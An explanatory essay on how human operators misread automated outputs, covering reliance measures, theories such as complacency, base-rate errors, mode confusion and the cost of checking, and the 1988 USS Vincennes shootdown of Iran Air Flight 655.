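# How people read and misread automated outputs, and whether training reduces over-reliance

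## What it means to read an automated output correctly

Many people now work with automated systems whose results they have to check. For example, a radiologist opens a scan on which software has marked a suspicious spot, or an air-defence crew watches a radar track that a computer has labelled as a missile. The operator is the person who must read, check, approve or override the result. The output is whatever the system presents, such as an alarm, a label, a score, a recommendation or a summary. The absence of an alarm is also an output, because people take it as a sign that nothing is wrong.

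Operators over-rely on an automated output when they follow it, or fail to check it, even though it is wrong, and they under-rely when they reject an output that is right. Researchers studied both errors in cockpits, ships and factories long before chatbots existed, and *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) dates a surge of experiments on AI advice to around 2020. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers and policymakers often want a person in the loop for lending, hiring and medical decisions to catch the system's mistakes. That person improves on the system only if they override wrong outputs and leave enough of the right ones alone.

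### Recommending, warning and acting

A decision aid, such as a navigation app, recommends or classifies and leaves the final decision to a person. When the app suggests a left turn, the driver of a hired van needs to know what it treats as the best route (usually the quickest), how old its map is, and whether anyone has entered the van's height. The correct reading of the suggestion is "this is the quickest route for an ordinary car, if the map is current". A driver who takes it to mean "this van fits under the bridge" has misread it, even if the van does fit.

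Other systems raise alarms. A smoke alarm reacts to particles in the air, which can come from burnt toast as well as from a fire. Suppose that a kitchen alarm never misses a fire, that toast sets it off once in fifty days, and that the kitchen catches fire once in twenty years. Over those twenty years, the alarm will sound about 146 times for toast and once for a fire. Any single alarm is then almost certainly false, but the right response is still to go and look, because looking takes a minute. The householder must also know that silence doesn't guarantee safety, since the battery may be flat and an ordinary smoke alarm does not detect carbon monoxide. In a 1997 review of research on automation, Parasuraman and Riley observed that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect a system. They attributed this partly to designers who set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the real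 event is.

A system may also act by itself unless somebody stops it. Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed and slows it behind traffic without waiting for the driver's approval. The driver has to know whether it is on, what it will do next, which hazards it does not respond to (on some models, a vehicle already standing still) and how many seconds are left to step in. If the driver does nothing, the system's action goes ahead, unlike a suggestion from the van driver's navigation app, which changes the route only if the driver follows it.

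### Four steps between the output and the decision

Suppose software draws a box around a spot on a chest X-ray and prints the number 87 beside it. The doctor first has to notice the box, which she could miss if it is on the second of two images and she is at the end of a long shift. She then has to understand the number. She may read 87 as an 87 per cent chance of cancer when the developer meant only that the spot looks more suspicious than 87 of every 100 spots the software has scored. If few of those spots were cancers, the true risk could be a small fraction of 87 per cent. Next, she has to judge whether the output is right about this patient, which takes evidence beyond the number, such as a scan from six years ago in which the spot looks the same. Finally, she has to act. Even if she concludes that the box is a false alarm, she may order a biopsy because the hospital's rules require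 one or because she fears blame.

The hospital's records will show only whether a biopsy took place. Reducing mistakes requires knowing which step failed, because teaching doctors what the score means doesn't help one who never saw the box, or one who realized it was wrong but was afraid to overrule it.

Laboratory experiments usually record only the final decision and infer whether participants noticed and understood the output. They also tend to make the output easy to notice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with AI advice. Participants had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing, and the researchers excluded anyone who twice failed a comprehension check. These precautions are sensible for a study of judgement, but they mean it provides little evidence about operators who overlook or misunderstand an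 output.

### Errors, trust and mental models

A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when the van driver turns towards the low bridge. An omission error is missing a problem because the system raised no alarm. Either may result from automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review from the University of Iowa, Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

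In older papers, researchers often use Parasuraman and Riley's terms "misuse" for over-reliance and "disuse" for under-reliance. Lee and See give an example of disuse from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. Researchers call under-reliance "algorithm aversion" when it reflects distrust of machines.

Complacency means habitually checking a system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. A householder who never tests the smoke alarm is complacent, even if nothing goes wrong for years. If the householder tests it every month, but the battery dies the day after a test and a fire goes undetected, complacency is not the cause. A missed failure therefore does not by itself prove complacency, though accident reports can suggest otherwise. Parasuraman and Riley list workload and the system's reliability among the factors that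 affect how well people monitor it.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, and it doesn't always follow from trust. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or distrust it but have no practical alternative. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire answers about relying on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = .425). The answers accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often participants followed the advice. A survey of staff trust is therefore weak evidence of how much they rely on a system.

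Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in the conditions at hand, and most of the difficulty lies in accounting for those conditions. Lee and See add two further properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the system's capability. Specificity is how far trust is tied to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole. A driver who has the same moderate trust in a navigation app everywhere may be right on average, but trust it too little on the motorway and too much on a new housing estate.

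People can adjust their trust in a system more finely when they have a good mental model of it. A mental model is a person's working idea of what a system does, when it fails and what it will do next. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) uses the term for an accurate understanding of what an AI can and cannot do, but people also act on inaccurate models, like the doctor who reads 87 as a probability.

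### How researchers measure reliance

The crudest measure of reliance is the agreement fraction, the share of all decisions that match the system's. It doesn't distinguish operators who relied on the system from those who would have reached the same answer alone.

Researchers often ask participants for an answer, show them the system's output, and ask again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed. The two answers can be used to calculate the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines as the number of decisions a person changed to agree with the system, divided by the number on which the two initially disagreed. An operator who initially disagrees with the system on 40 cases and adopts its answer in 10 of them has a switch fraction of 0.25.

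Asking people for their own answer before they see the output may change the behaviour that researchers want to record. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions involve no independent first answer, and that people may anchor on one once they have given it. Answering first is also a form of cognitive forcing, a task step that makes people think before they can accept an output.

For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice:

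weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (system's estimate − first estimate)

If a buyer values a used car at €8,000, sees a system's estimate of €10,000 and settles on €9,000, she has given the advice a weight of one half. A weight of zero would mean that she ignored it, and a weight of one that she adopted it. If the car is really worth €9,800, the system's estimate was also wrong, but it was closer than hers, so moving towards it made her more accurate. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, count such a move as good reliance in an estimation task. In their multiple-choice task, where every wrong option is equally wrong, they count following wrong advice as over-reliance.

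The agreement and switch fractions do not show whether the operator was right to follow, and neither does the weight of advice. For that, researchers count acceptance separately for right and wrong outputs, as in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), where people adopted the AI's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. With a first answer on record, four outcomes are informative:

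| First answer | Output | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the system |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Two ratios summarise the table. Relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong answers that people corrected after seeing a right output. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right answers that they kept after seeing a wrong output. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports the complementary failure rates, which are how often people switched to a wrong output and how often they refused to switch to a right one. It also counts only cases where the person initially disagreed with the output.

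The table omits every case in which the operator's first answer already matched the output because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can infer reliance from them. When an operator starts with a wrong answer, sees the same wrong answer from the system and keeps it, an older convention counts this as over-reliance and a newer one leaves it out. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each convention, so two published rates of over-reliance may not measure the same thing.

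All of these counts also assume that someone can judge each output right or wrong, or at least better or worse than the operator's own answer. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this is harder with chatbots. A conversation runs over many turns with no single point at which the user accepts an output, a summary may be accurate except for one sentence, and career advice can't be checked against a correct answer. They propose measuring how much of a chatbot's text users keep in their final version and whether they open the sources. In their view, a person who adopts a lot of the text and verifies very little may be over-relying even when the usual measures show no problem.

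### One hundred choices

An invented example shows what the separate counts add. A system advises on 100 two-way choices and is right on 75 of them. Ann accepts every output and scores 75. Ben is more sceptical and overrides 30 outputs, of which 20 were right and 10 wrong. Because each choice has only two options, he corrects the 10 wrong outputs but turns the 20 right ones into errors. He keeps the other 55 right outputs, so his scepticism gives him a score of 65, ten points lower than Ann's.

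| Operator | Right outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, who overrides nothing | 0 of 75 | 25 of 25 | 75 |
| Ben, who overrides 30 | 20 of 75 | 15 of 25 | 65 |
| Dan, who overrides 30 at random (average) | 22.5 of 75 | 17.5 of 25 | 60 |
| Cara, who overrides 20 | 5 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 85 |

Ben has some sense of when the system is wrong. A third of the outputs he overrode were wrong, compared with a quarter of all outputs. He also scores higher than Dan, whose expected score, using a formula from Schoeffer and colleagues, is 0.70 × 75 + 0.30 × 25 = 60. But overriding raises the score only when more than half of the overridden outputs are wrong, and Ben falls well short of that. A study that reported over-reliance alone would rank him above Ann, since he accepted 15 wrong outputs and she accepted 25. Mishra and colleagues observed almost the same pattern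 in their car buyers, who overrode 30.5 per cent of the outputs of a system that was right 75 per cent of the time. More than two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct outputs.

The number of overrides is a poor guide to how well a person did. Someone who overrides 30 of these 100 outputs could score as low as 45, if all 30 were right, or as high as 95, if the 30 include all 25 wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates how often a person follows recommendations from how well that person tells cases apart. By the reasoning of Schoeffer and colleagues, nobody who overrides 50 or more of the 100 outputs can score higher than the system does alone, however well they choose. If the system is right on 90, that limit falls to 20.

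These scores count all errors equally, but in real work some errors usually do more harm than others. If rejecting a right output does one unit of harm and accepting a wrong one does *k* units, Ann's total harm is 25*k* and Ben's is 15*k* + 20. The two are equal at *k* = 2, so Ben is the safer operator, despite his lower score, if accepting a wrong output does more than twice the harm of rejecting a right one. Cara's total is 10*k* + 5, which is lower than Ben's for any *k*.

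## Theories of how misreadings arise

Two operators can accept the same false alarm for different reasons. One may be busy with another task and never look at the evidence, while the other looks carefully but mistakes the detector's advertised accuracy for the probability that the alarm is correct. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for such errors. Some are competing explanations, but others could easily operate together in one person.

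### Lost practice and lost awareness

An early and influential account came from the control rooms of process plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators with the rest, which is mostly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. This is the hardest part of the job, and operators now have less practice for it because they no longer learn how the plant behaves by running it every day.

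An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing above and below the target. Bainbridge worried that after a long spell of only monitoring, the experienced operator becomes a beginner again. He may be unable to tell whether a dial is swinging because the plant is faulty or because his last correction was too large. Since he takes over only when something has gone wrong, he needs more skill than on an ordinary day. She thought classroom teaching was a poor substitute for practice because people understand and remember little of what they never use. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

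Operators who only watch also lose track of the current situation, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. People who run a plant by hand keep in mind what it is doing and what it will do next. This understanding takes time to build, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been watching doesn't have it when the alarm sounds. Even a skilled person can then misread a pressure warning, because its meaning depends on whether a colleague opened a valve ten minutes ago.

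Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct. Bainbridge thought that when a computer makes decisions because human judgement is not good enough, asking a person to judge which ones to accept is "an impossible task".

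If she is right, people who once ran a process by hand should handle its failures better than people who have only monitored it, and both should do better with recent practice and a few minutes to think. Operators of systems that seldom fail should be the least prepared, which is why she thought the most successful systems might need the most operator training. Her argument would be seriously weakened if career-long monitors diagnosed faults as well as people who regularly run the process. The paper supports its reasoning with other people's studies and some plant anecdotes, so it does not settle whether she is right. The half-hour limit concerns displays on which almost nothing happens, so it is weak evidence about a radiologist who reads a new scan every few minutes.

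In an anecdote about under-reliance, Bainbridge described a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She linked this to the value people place on their own skill. A monitoring job is boring and carries heavy responsibility, yet it gives people no chance to maintain the skills they may need.

### Where attention goes

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on complacency and on automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate subjects, and traces both largely to how people allocate attention.

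Suppose an operator controls one process by hand while a computer controls another. The manual process drifts within seconds if she looks away, but the automated one almost never drifts, so she checks it less. When nothing bad happens, she checks it even less. When the automation fails, she misses the failure, which is an omission error. With a decision aid, the same habit leads her to stop opening the data behind each recommendation, or to look at them without taking them in. She then acts on a wrong recommendation, which is a commission error.

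Parasuraman and Manzey found that operators become complacent about automation when several tasks compete for their attention. They also concluded that this complacency affects experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not remove it, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. If they are right, telling people to be careful will achieve little unless it changes where they look.

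On this account, operators should miss the fewest failures when the automated task is their only one, and more as other tasks are added. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation of simple connected units that reproduces several results from the experiments. These include the decline in monitoring, the effects of task complexity and variable reliability, and the effect of periodically returning control to the operator. The simulation shows that one fairly simple mechanism could produce all of these results, though other mechanisms might too.

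Some evidence fits the attention account less well. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) cites an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which found automation bias in people who had only one task and linked it more to mental load than to the number of tasks. Attention may still lapse within a single task, such as comparing a recommendation with ten laboratory results. But if inattention includes both looking away and looking without taking in the information, it can explain almost any missed error. A fair test needs a measure of attention that does not depend on the error, such as eye tracking followed by a memory test. If people who followed a wrong recommendation had studied the contrary evidence for as long as those who rejected it, and remembered it equally well, inattention could not explain why they followed it.

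Researchers also disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are one phenomenon or two. Romeo and Conti, who reviewed 35 studies, describe the field as divided and use the terms interchangeably. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish them by the type of failure, linking automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. The distinction matters in practice because wrong advice gives operators something to check, whereas they can catch a missing alarm only if they are already searching without a prompt.

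Alberdi et al. raised a broader objection in 2009. They argued that complacency often seems to explain errors that really come from making complex decisions under uncertainty, in which people use the computer differently from case to case. For example, a doctor who is unsure about a faint shadow on a scan may treat the absence of a computer mark as evidence that the shadow is harmless. If the shadow turns out to be a tumour, her mistake was giving the output too much weight, not being inattentive.

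### Misread probabilities

How much weight an output deserves depends on how likely it is to be correct, but operators often rely on a different probability, such as the system's detection rate. Suppose a detector flags 95 per cent of hostile objects and 1 per cent of harmless ones, and scans 100,000 objects, of which 100 are hostile. It would be expected to flag 95 hostile objects and 999 harmless ones, so only about 9 per cent of its flags would be correct.

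| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The detector raises 1,094 flags, and 95 of them are right, which is 8.7 per cent. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

chance that a flagged object is hostile = (0.95 × 0.001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087

The flag is still very informative, because it raises the chance that an object is hostile from 0.1 per cent to 8.7 per cent. That increase justifies a closer look, but 8.7 per cent is far too low to justify shooting.

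Most of the false flags arise because harmless objects are so common. If 1,000 of the 100,000 objects were hostile instead of 100, 49 per cent of the same detector's flags would be correct, and with 10,000 hostile objects, 91 per cent would be. Catching more of the hostile objects hardly helps when they are rare. A detector that caught all 100 would raise the share of correct flags only to 9.1 per cent, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 16 per cent.

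An operator could easily take "95 per cent" for the chance that a flag is right, because "95 per cent of hostile objects are flagged" and "95 per cent of flagged objects are hostile" contain nearly the same words. The difference is obvious with familiar things, since most professional basketball players are tall but very few tall people are professional basketball players. The manufacturer can also measure the detection rate in a laboratory, whereas the share of flags that are right depends on where the customer uses the device and may be unknown. Finally, the operator's screen may show only flagged objects, so nothing reminds her of the 98,901 harmless ones that the detector passed over.

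Training can make over-reliance worse if hostile objects are more common in exercises than in the field. If half the objects in an exercise are hostile and 99 per cent of the system's flags are right, trainees will correctly learn to believe the flags. If they then use the same system where one object in a thousand is hostile, they will be wrong to believe about nine in ten of them.

Operators can make the same mistake with a confidence score, and it is more tempting because the score looks like exactly the number they need. Suppose that half of the objects in a test were hostile, and that 95 per cent of the objects with a score of 95 were hostile. The odds that an object with that score was hostile were then 19 to 1. If the system is moved to a place where one object in a thousand is hostile, the odds fall to 19 to 999, a probability of slightly under 2 per cent, even if each type of object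 looks just as it did in the test. Many scores, like the 87 beside the spot on the chest X-ray, are not probabilities even in the test.

Tatasciore et al. (2024) found that participants relied less on automated advice when its stated confidence was low. They rejected wrong advice more often, but they accepted correct advice less often, took longer and reported a higher workload. The confidence information had no net effect on the results.

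If misread probabilities cause over-reliance, operators who learn that "about 9 in 100 flags are right" should follow fewer false flags than those who learn only that the detector "catches 95 per cent". If operators who can state the correct figure still follow just as many false flags, something else is causing the over-reliance. Experience should also correct the mistake if operators learn which flags were false, so the misreading should be worst among newcomers and in work where nobody finds out whether the flag was right. After several hundred false alarms, however, operators may overcorrect and ignore true alarms. The arithmetic is certain, but it does not establish how often working operators make this mistake.

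### Mode confusion

An operator who understands a display can still misread it if she is wrong about which state, or mode, the system is in. On early Airbus A320 airliners, pilots used one knob to set either an angle of descent or a rate of descent, depending on the selected mode. The display showed −3.3 for an angle of 3.3 degrees and −33 for 3,300 feet a minute, which is about four times as steep at approach speed. French investigators considered this kind of mix-up one possible explanation for a 1992 crash near Strasbourg.

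Confusion about a system's mode is most likely when one control or signal has several meanings, when the system changes mode by itself, and when the only sign of the change is small. Decision aids have modes too. An analyst's screen may hide low-priority items until someone changes a filter, so she may think an empty list means there are no items at all when there are only no urgent ones. A chatbot may search a company's documents for some questions and answer others without searching. An air-defence crew may believe that a battery will wait for approval when it is set to fire automatically.

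In all these cases, the operator may have a sound mental model of what each mode does and be wrong only about which one is active. She can make this mistake while paying close attention, which distinguishes mode confusion from complacency. Mode confusion can lead to under-reliance as well as over-reliance. For example, a driver who thinks cruise control is off may override it when it was about to slow the car correctly.

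If mode confusion is causing errors, they should cluster around controls with more than one meaning and soon after the system changes mode automatically. Researchers can test this by pausing a simulation and asking operators which mode the system is in. If those who answer wrongly make no more errors than those who answer correctly, the confusion is not causing the errors. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and the same reasoning suggests that their mode changes should be easy to notice too.

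### The cost of checking

All the explanations so far treat an unchecked wrong output as a failure of skill, attention or understanding. It may instead follow from a reasonable decision not to check. The expected value of a check is:

value of a check = chance that the output is wrong × chance that the check catches the error × loss avoided

Suppose a system is wrong 2 per cent of the time, an uncaught error does 100 units of harm, and a check catches 80 per cent of errors. Each check then prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.80 × 100 = 1.6 units of harm. If the time and effort of checking are equivalent to 2 units, skipping the check is rational. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the same check prevents an average of 4 units of harm, so the operator should make it. The break-even error rate is 2.5 per cent.

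If 2 per cent of 1,000 outputs are wrong, an operator who never checks accepts 20 wrong outputs and loses 2,000 units. An operator who checks everything catches 16 of the errors but spends 2,000 units on checking and loses 400 on the errors she misses, for a total of 2,400. If an experiment counted only accepted errors, the operator who never checks would have an over-reliance rate of 100 per cent, even though she made the better choice.

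Checking is worth even less if it sometimes leads people to reject correct outputs. If people who check a correct output reject it 1 per cent of the time, and each such rejection also loses 100 units, then at a 2 per cent error rate the expected loss per check is 0.98 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.98 units. This reduces the value of a check from 1.6 to 0.62 units.

The calculation also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose the error rate is 5 per cent but the operator suffers only a tenth of the harm, perhaps because patients or customers suffer the rest. The check is worth 4 units to everyone combined but only 0.4 to her. She still bears the full burden of checking, which is 2 units, perhaps by staying late, so she has a personal reason to skip a check that is worth making overall.

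An operator must also estimate the error rate from limited experience. If the true rate is 2 per cent, more than a third of operators who examine 50 outputs will find no errors. At 5 per cent, about one in thirteen will find none. An operator who sensibly stops checking when the rate is 2 per cent has no way to notice if a software update raises it to 5 per cent, which makes not checking a mistake.

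People seem to weigh effort against benefit in roughly this way. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that people choose, often without full awareness, between relying on an AI and making the effort to engage with the task. They asked participants which of four exits led out of a maze and showed them suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. When participants saw only the suggestion, they followed wrong ones more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, which are easier to solve. In another experiment, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer, and they followed fewer wrong suggestions for the larger bonus. By the formula above, a perfect check was worth at most about a quarter of a cent with the small bonus and at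 least ten cents with the large one. Over-reliance on large mazes also fell when a drawn path made the suggestion easier to check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is a strategic choice rather than an inevitable feature of human thinking. Bainbridge cites a study that shows the effort checking can take. Computer assistance made performance worse in that study because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. On this view, an employer who wants more checking should make it easier or reward it, rather than blame operators for being biased.

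Others see a real bias. Romeo and Conti relate automation bias to the "cognitive miser" hypothesis that people generally save mental effort where they can. Someone with that habit may skip a check even when it is clearly worth making. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that instructions do not prevent automation bias, even in experts, which also suggests a real bias.

The maze experiments fit both views. People checked more when checking paid more, but someone can respond to a bonus and still check far too little. Researchers could run a sharper test by fixing the error rate, the loss from a missed error and the effort of checking, and telling participants all three. Incentives would be the better explanation if over-reliance then disappeared, but if people still skipped checks that were clearly worthwhile, that would be a bias. These numbers are rarely known in workplaces, so a claim that a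 particular operator is biased is often unproven. It is safest to call over-reliance a bias only when the check was worth making given what the operator knew and stood to gain or lose.

### Verification complexity

Lyell and Coiera use the term "verification complexity" for how hard it is to confirm that an automated system is working correctly. Romeo and Conti summarize Lyell and Coiera's review as finding that people are more likely to trust a system too much when its work is harder to verify.

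The difficulty of checking an answer can differ greatly from the difficulty of finding it. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute or two. By contrast, a summary of a 300-page report takes two minutes to read, but the only sure way to check whether it omits something important is to read the report.

The absence of an alarm is usually harder to verify than an alarm. In the detector example, an operator who investigates every flag finds one hostile object for about every 12 flags. To find the 5 hostile objects that the detector missed, she would have to search 98,906 unflagged objects, or nearly 20,000 for each one. Omission errors should therefore be harder to prevent than commission errors, even among conscientious people.

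In the cost model, high verification complexity raises the cost of a check and makes it less likely to succeed. At the 5 per cent error rate, a check that costs 4 units and catches only 40 per cent of errors is worth 2 units, so a check that was worthwhile at lower complexity no longer is. To address part of this problem, Bainbridge had already proposed that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if others would be more efficient.

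The evidence on complexity is mixed. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell and colleagues expected complex prescribing tasks and interruptions to increase automation bias. Participants missed errors that the system failed to flag and acted on wrong alerts, but neither complexity nor interruptions made a difference. The interruption result also fits poorly with the attention account. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) cites an experiment by Toker and Akgun in which people used less AI-generated text when their assignments required higher-order thinking. In the maze tasks, by contrast, people relied more on AI when the tasks were harder.

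These results may be compatible if the difficulty of a task is separate from the difficulty of verifying the output. A more complicated patient does not necessarily make it harder to look up whether a drug is safe. A harder maze leaves the suggested exit just as easy to accept, while a harder essay question may leave the AI's draft visibly inadequate. To test this explanation, researchers would need to measure how hard the output is to verify before they see the results, for example by timing people who have been told to check it. Otherwise they can explain any result by deciding afterwards that the output was easy or hard to verify.

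### What each remedy would have to change

Training is most likely to help with misread probabilities, mode confusion and lost practice. A course can teach people what share of flags is right and when the system changes mode, and a simulator can let them practise running the process by hand. Training can do less about the effort of checking. In the example with a 2 per cent error rate, teaching operators to catch every error would raise the value of a check from 1.6 units to 2, which only just justifies the effort. To reduce complacency, training would also have to change where people look, and Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives little reason to expect that.

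Realistic practice for rare events is hard to arrange. An exercise with one hostile object in a thousand would teach trainees the right expectations but give them almost no practice with hostile objects, while an exercise full of hostile objects would give them plenty of practice but teach them to believe every flag. Bainbridge similarly argued that operators would stop trusting a system that was made to fail artificially often to keep them alert.

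Cross-training, in which team members learn one another's jobs, would have to work mainly by giving people practice and improving their mental models. In its strongest form, people exchange roles. With a machine, this means the operator does the system's part of the work for a while. She keeps her skills, knows the current situation and may discover which cases are hard for the system. Returning control to her at intervals may also bring her attention back to the automated task. Exchanging roles doesn't make hostile objects any less rare, and later checks take less effort only if she has become quicker at them.

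Task design can directly reduce verification complexity and the effort of checking by putting the evidence beside the recommendation or breaking a long output into parts that people can check separately. It can also clearly show the current mode and the share of recent flags that proved right. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret cognitive forcing as a change in the effort involved. Operators who must work out their own answer before they see the system's have already spent the effort that accepting the output would have saved.

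Any of these remedies can also backfire. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea of irony, a solution that makes the problem worse, to the field's reliance on training, procedures and design. A hospital might respond to a missed error by adding a confirmation screen to every check. If the screen raises the effort of a check from 2 units to 3 and catches no additional errors, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile rises from 2.5 to 3.75 per cent. Doctors using a system that is wrong 3 per cent of the time would then no longer have good reason to check it.

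## Air-defence accidents and what they showed about training

Investigators of military accidents can sometimes compare what operators believed with what their equipment recorded. The best-documented case is from 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing the roughly 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system used radar, computers and displays to track many aircraft at once and direct missiles at them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony for the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988).

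Aegis did not identify types of aircraft, as Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out when he reviewed Fogarty's findings. It supplied a position, course, speed, altitude and transponder code, and the crew had to work out what kind of aircraft they belonged to. The radar operators could not even tell how large the aircraft was. People sometimes wrongly describe the accident as one in which Aegis identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew overruled it.

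### How the Vincennes crew misread an airliner

Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used, 27 minutes late. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. An operator labelled the new contact as unknown and assumed hostile. The identification supervisor checked the timetable of commercial flights and then the aircraft's transponder, a radio that replies to coded signals from the ground or a ship.

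Normally only military aircraft answer in Mode II, while both military and civilian aircraft answer in Mode III. The airliner answered in Mode III throughout its flight. However, the supervisor saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced a possible F-14.

Fogarty's team traced this to a quirk of the equipment. When the supervisor selected an aircraft, his set received replies from the area around it. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the reception area stayed where it was unless he moved it by hand. He left it near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground could have answered, because atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that morning. The supervisor may have read the code correctly and been wrong only about where it came from, an error that resembles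 mode confusion.

Another crew member then labelled the aircraft "F-14" on one of the large screens at the front of the control room, so anyone who looked up saw a colleague's guess alongside the radar data.

The second error concerned altitude. When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer who passed tactical information to the officers began reporting that it was descending, although it was still climbing. He repeated this whenever the voice circuit was free, and towards the end he was reportedly shouting. An aircraft diving at the ship would look like an attacker.

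| | Recorded by the ship's computers | Believed or reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft type | Nothing | F-14 fighter |
| Transponder | Mode III only, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, as well as Mode III |
| Altitude | Steady climb, to 13,500 feet when the missile hit | Descending, at 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | 445 knots |

Altitude appeared as one number on a small readout at each console, not on the large screens. Captain Rogers, who commanded the ship, was using his large screen to follow the gunboats, and he usually left the small readouts to operators who were better trained to use them. His air-warfare adviser had a readout directly in front of him. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, concluded that a quick look at it would have shown the adviser that the altitude was rising. The adviser testified that he had no reason to doubt colleagues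 who had been reliable before.

The officers therefore failed at the first step, noticing the system's output, and relied on a spoken report instead. This was not algorithm aversion, because they did not weigh the correct altitude and reject it. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information.

It is less clear why the petty officer reported a descent. A Navy psychiatrist and physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that a man already convinced he was watching an attack unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also allowed that the petty officer may have called out only the range, which was falling, and his listeners took it for altitude, or that he may have confused the two numbers himself. This is plausible because "eleven, ten, nine" could mean either miles or thousands of feet. Requiring a unit with every number would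 prevent that kind of mix-up but would do little for someone who sees what he expects to see.

The crew's memories don't resolve the question. Several of them remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet before or at the moment of firing, but the computers did not record that altitude until 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreckage was falling. Some of the crew apparently remembered a real reading as coming earlier than it did.

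Other people read the same aircraft correctly. One officer in the control room noticed that it was slowly climbing, jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. The ship's radio warnings to the aircraft gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two men took it for a flight carrying pilgrims, and their captain judged that it was no threat. But the Sides was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards it, so this isn't good evidence that the frigate's crew was better trained.

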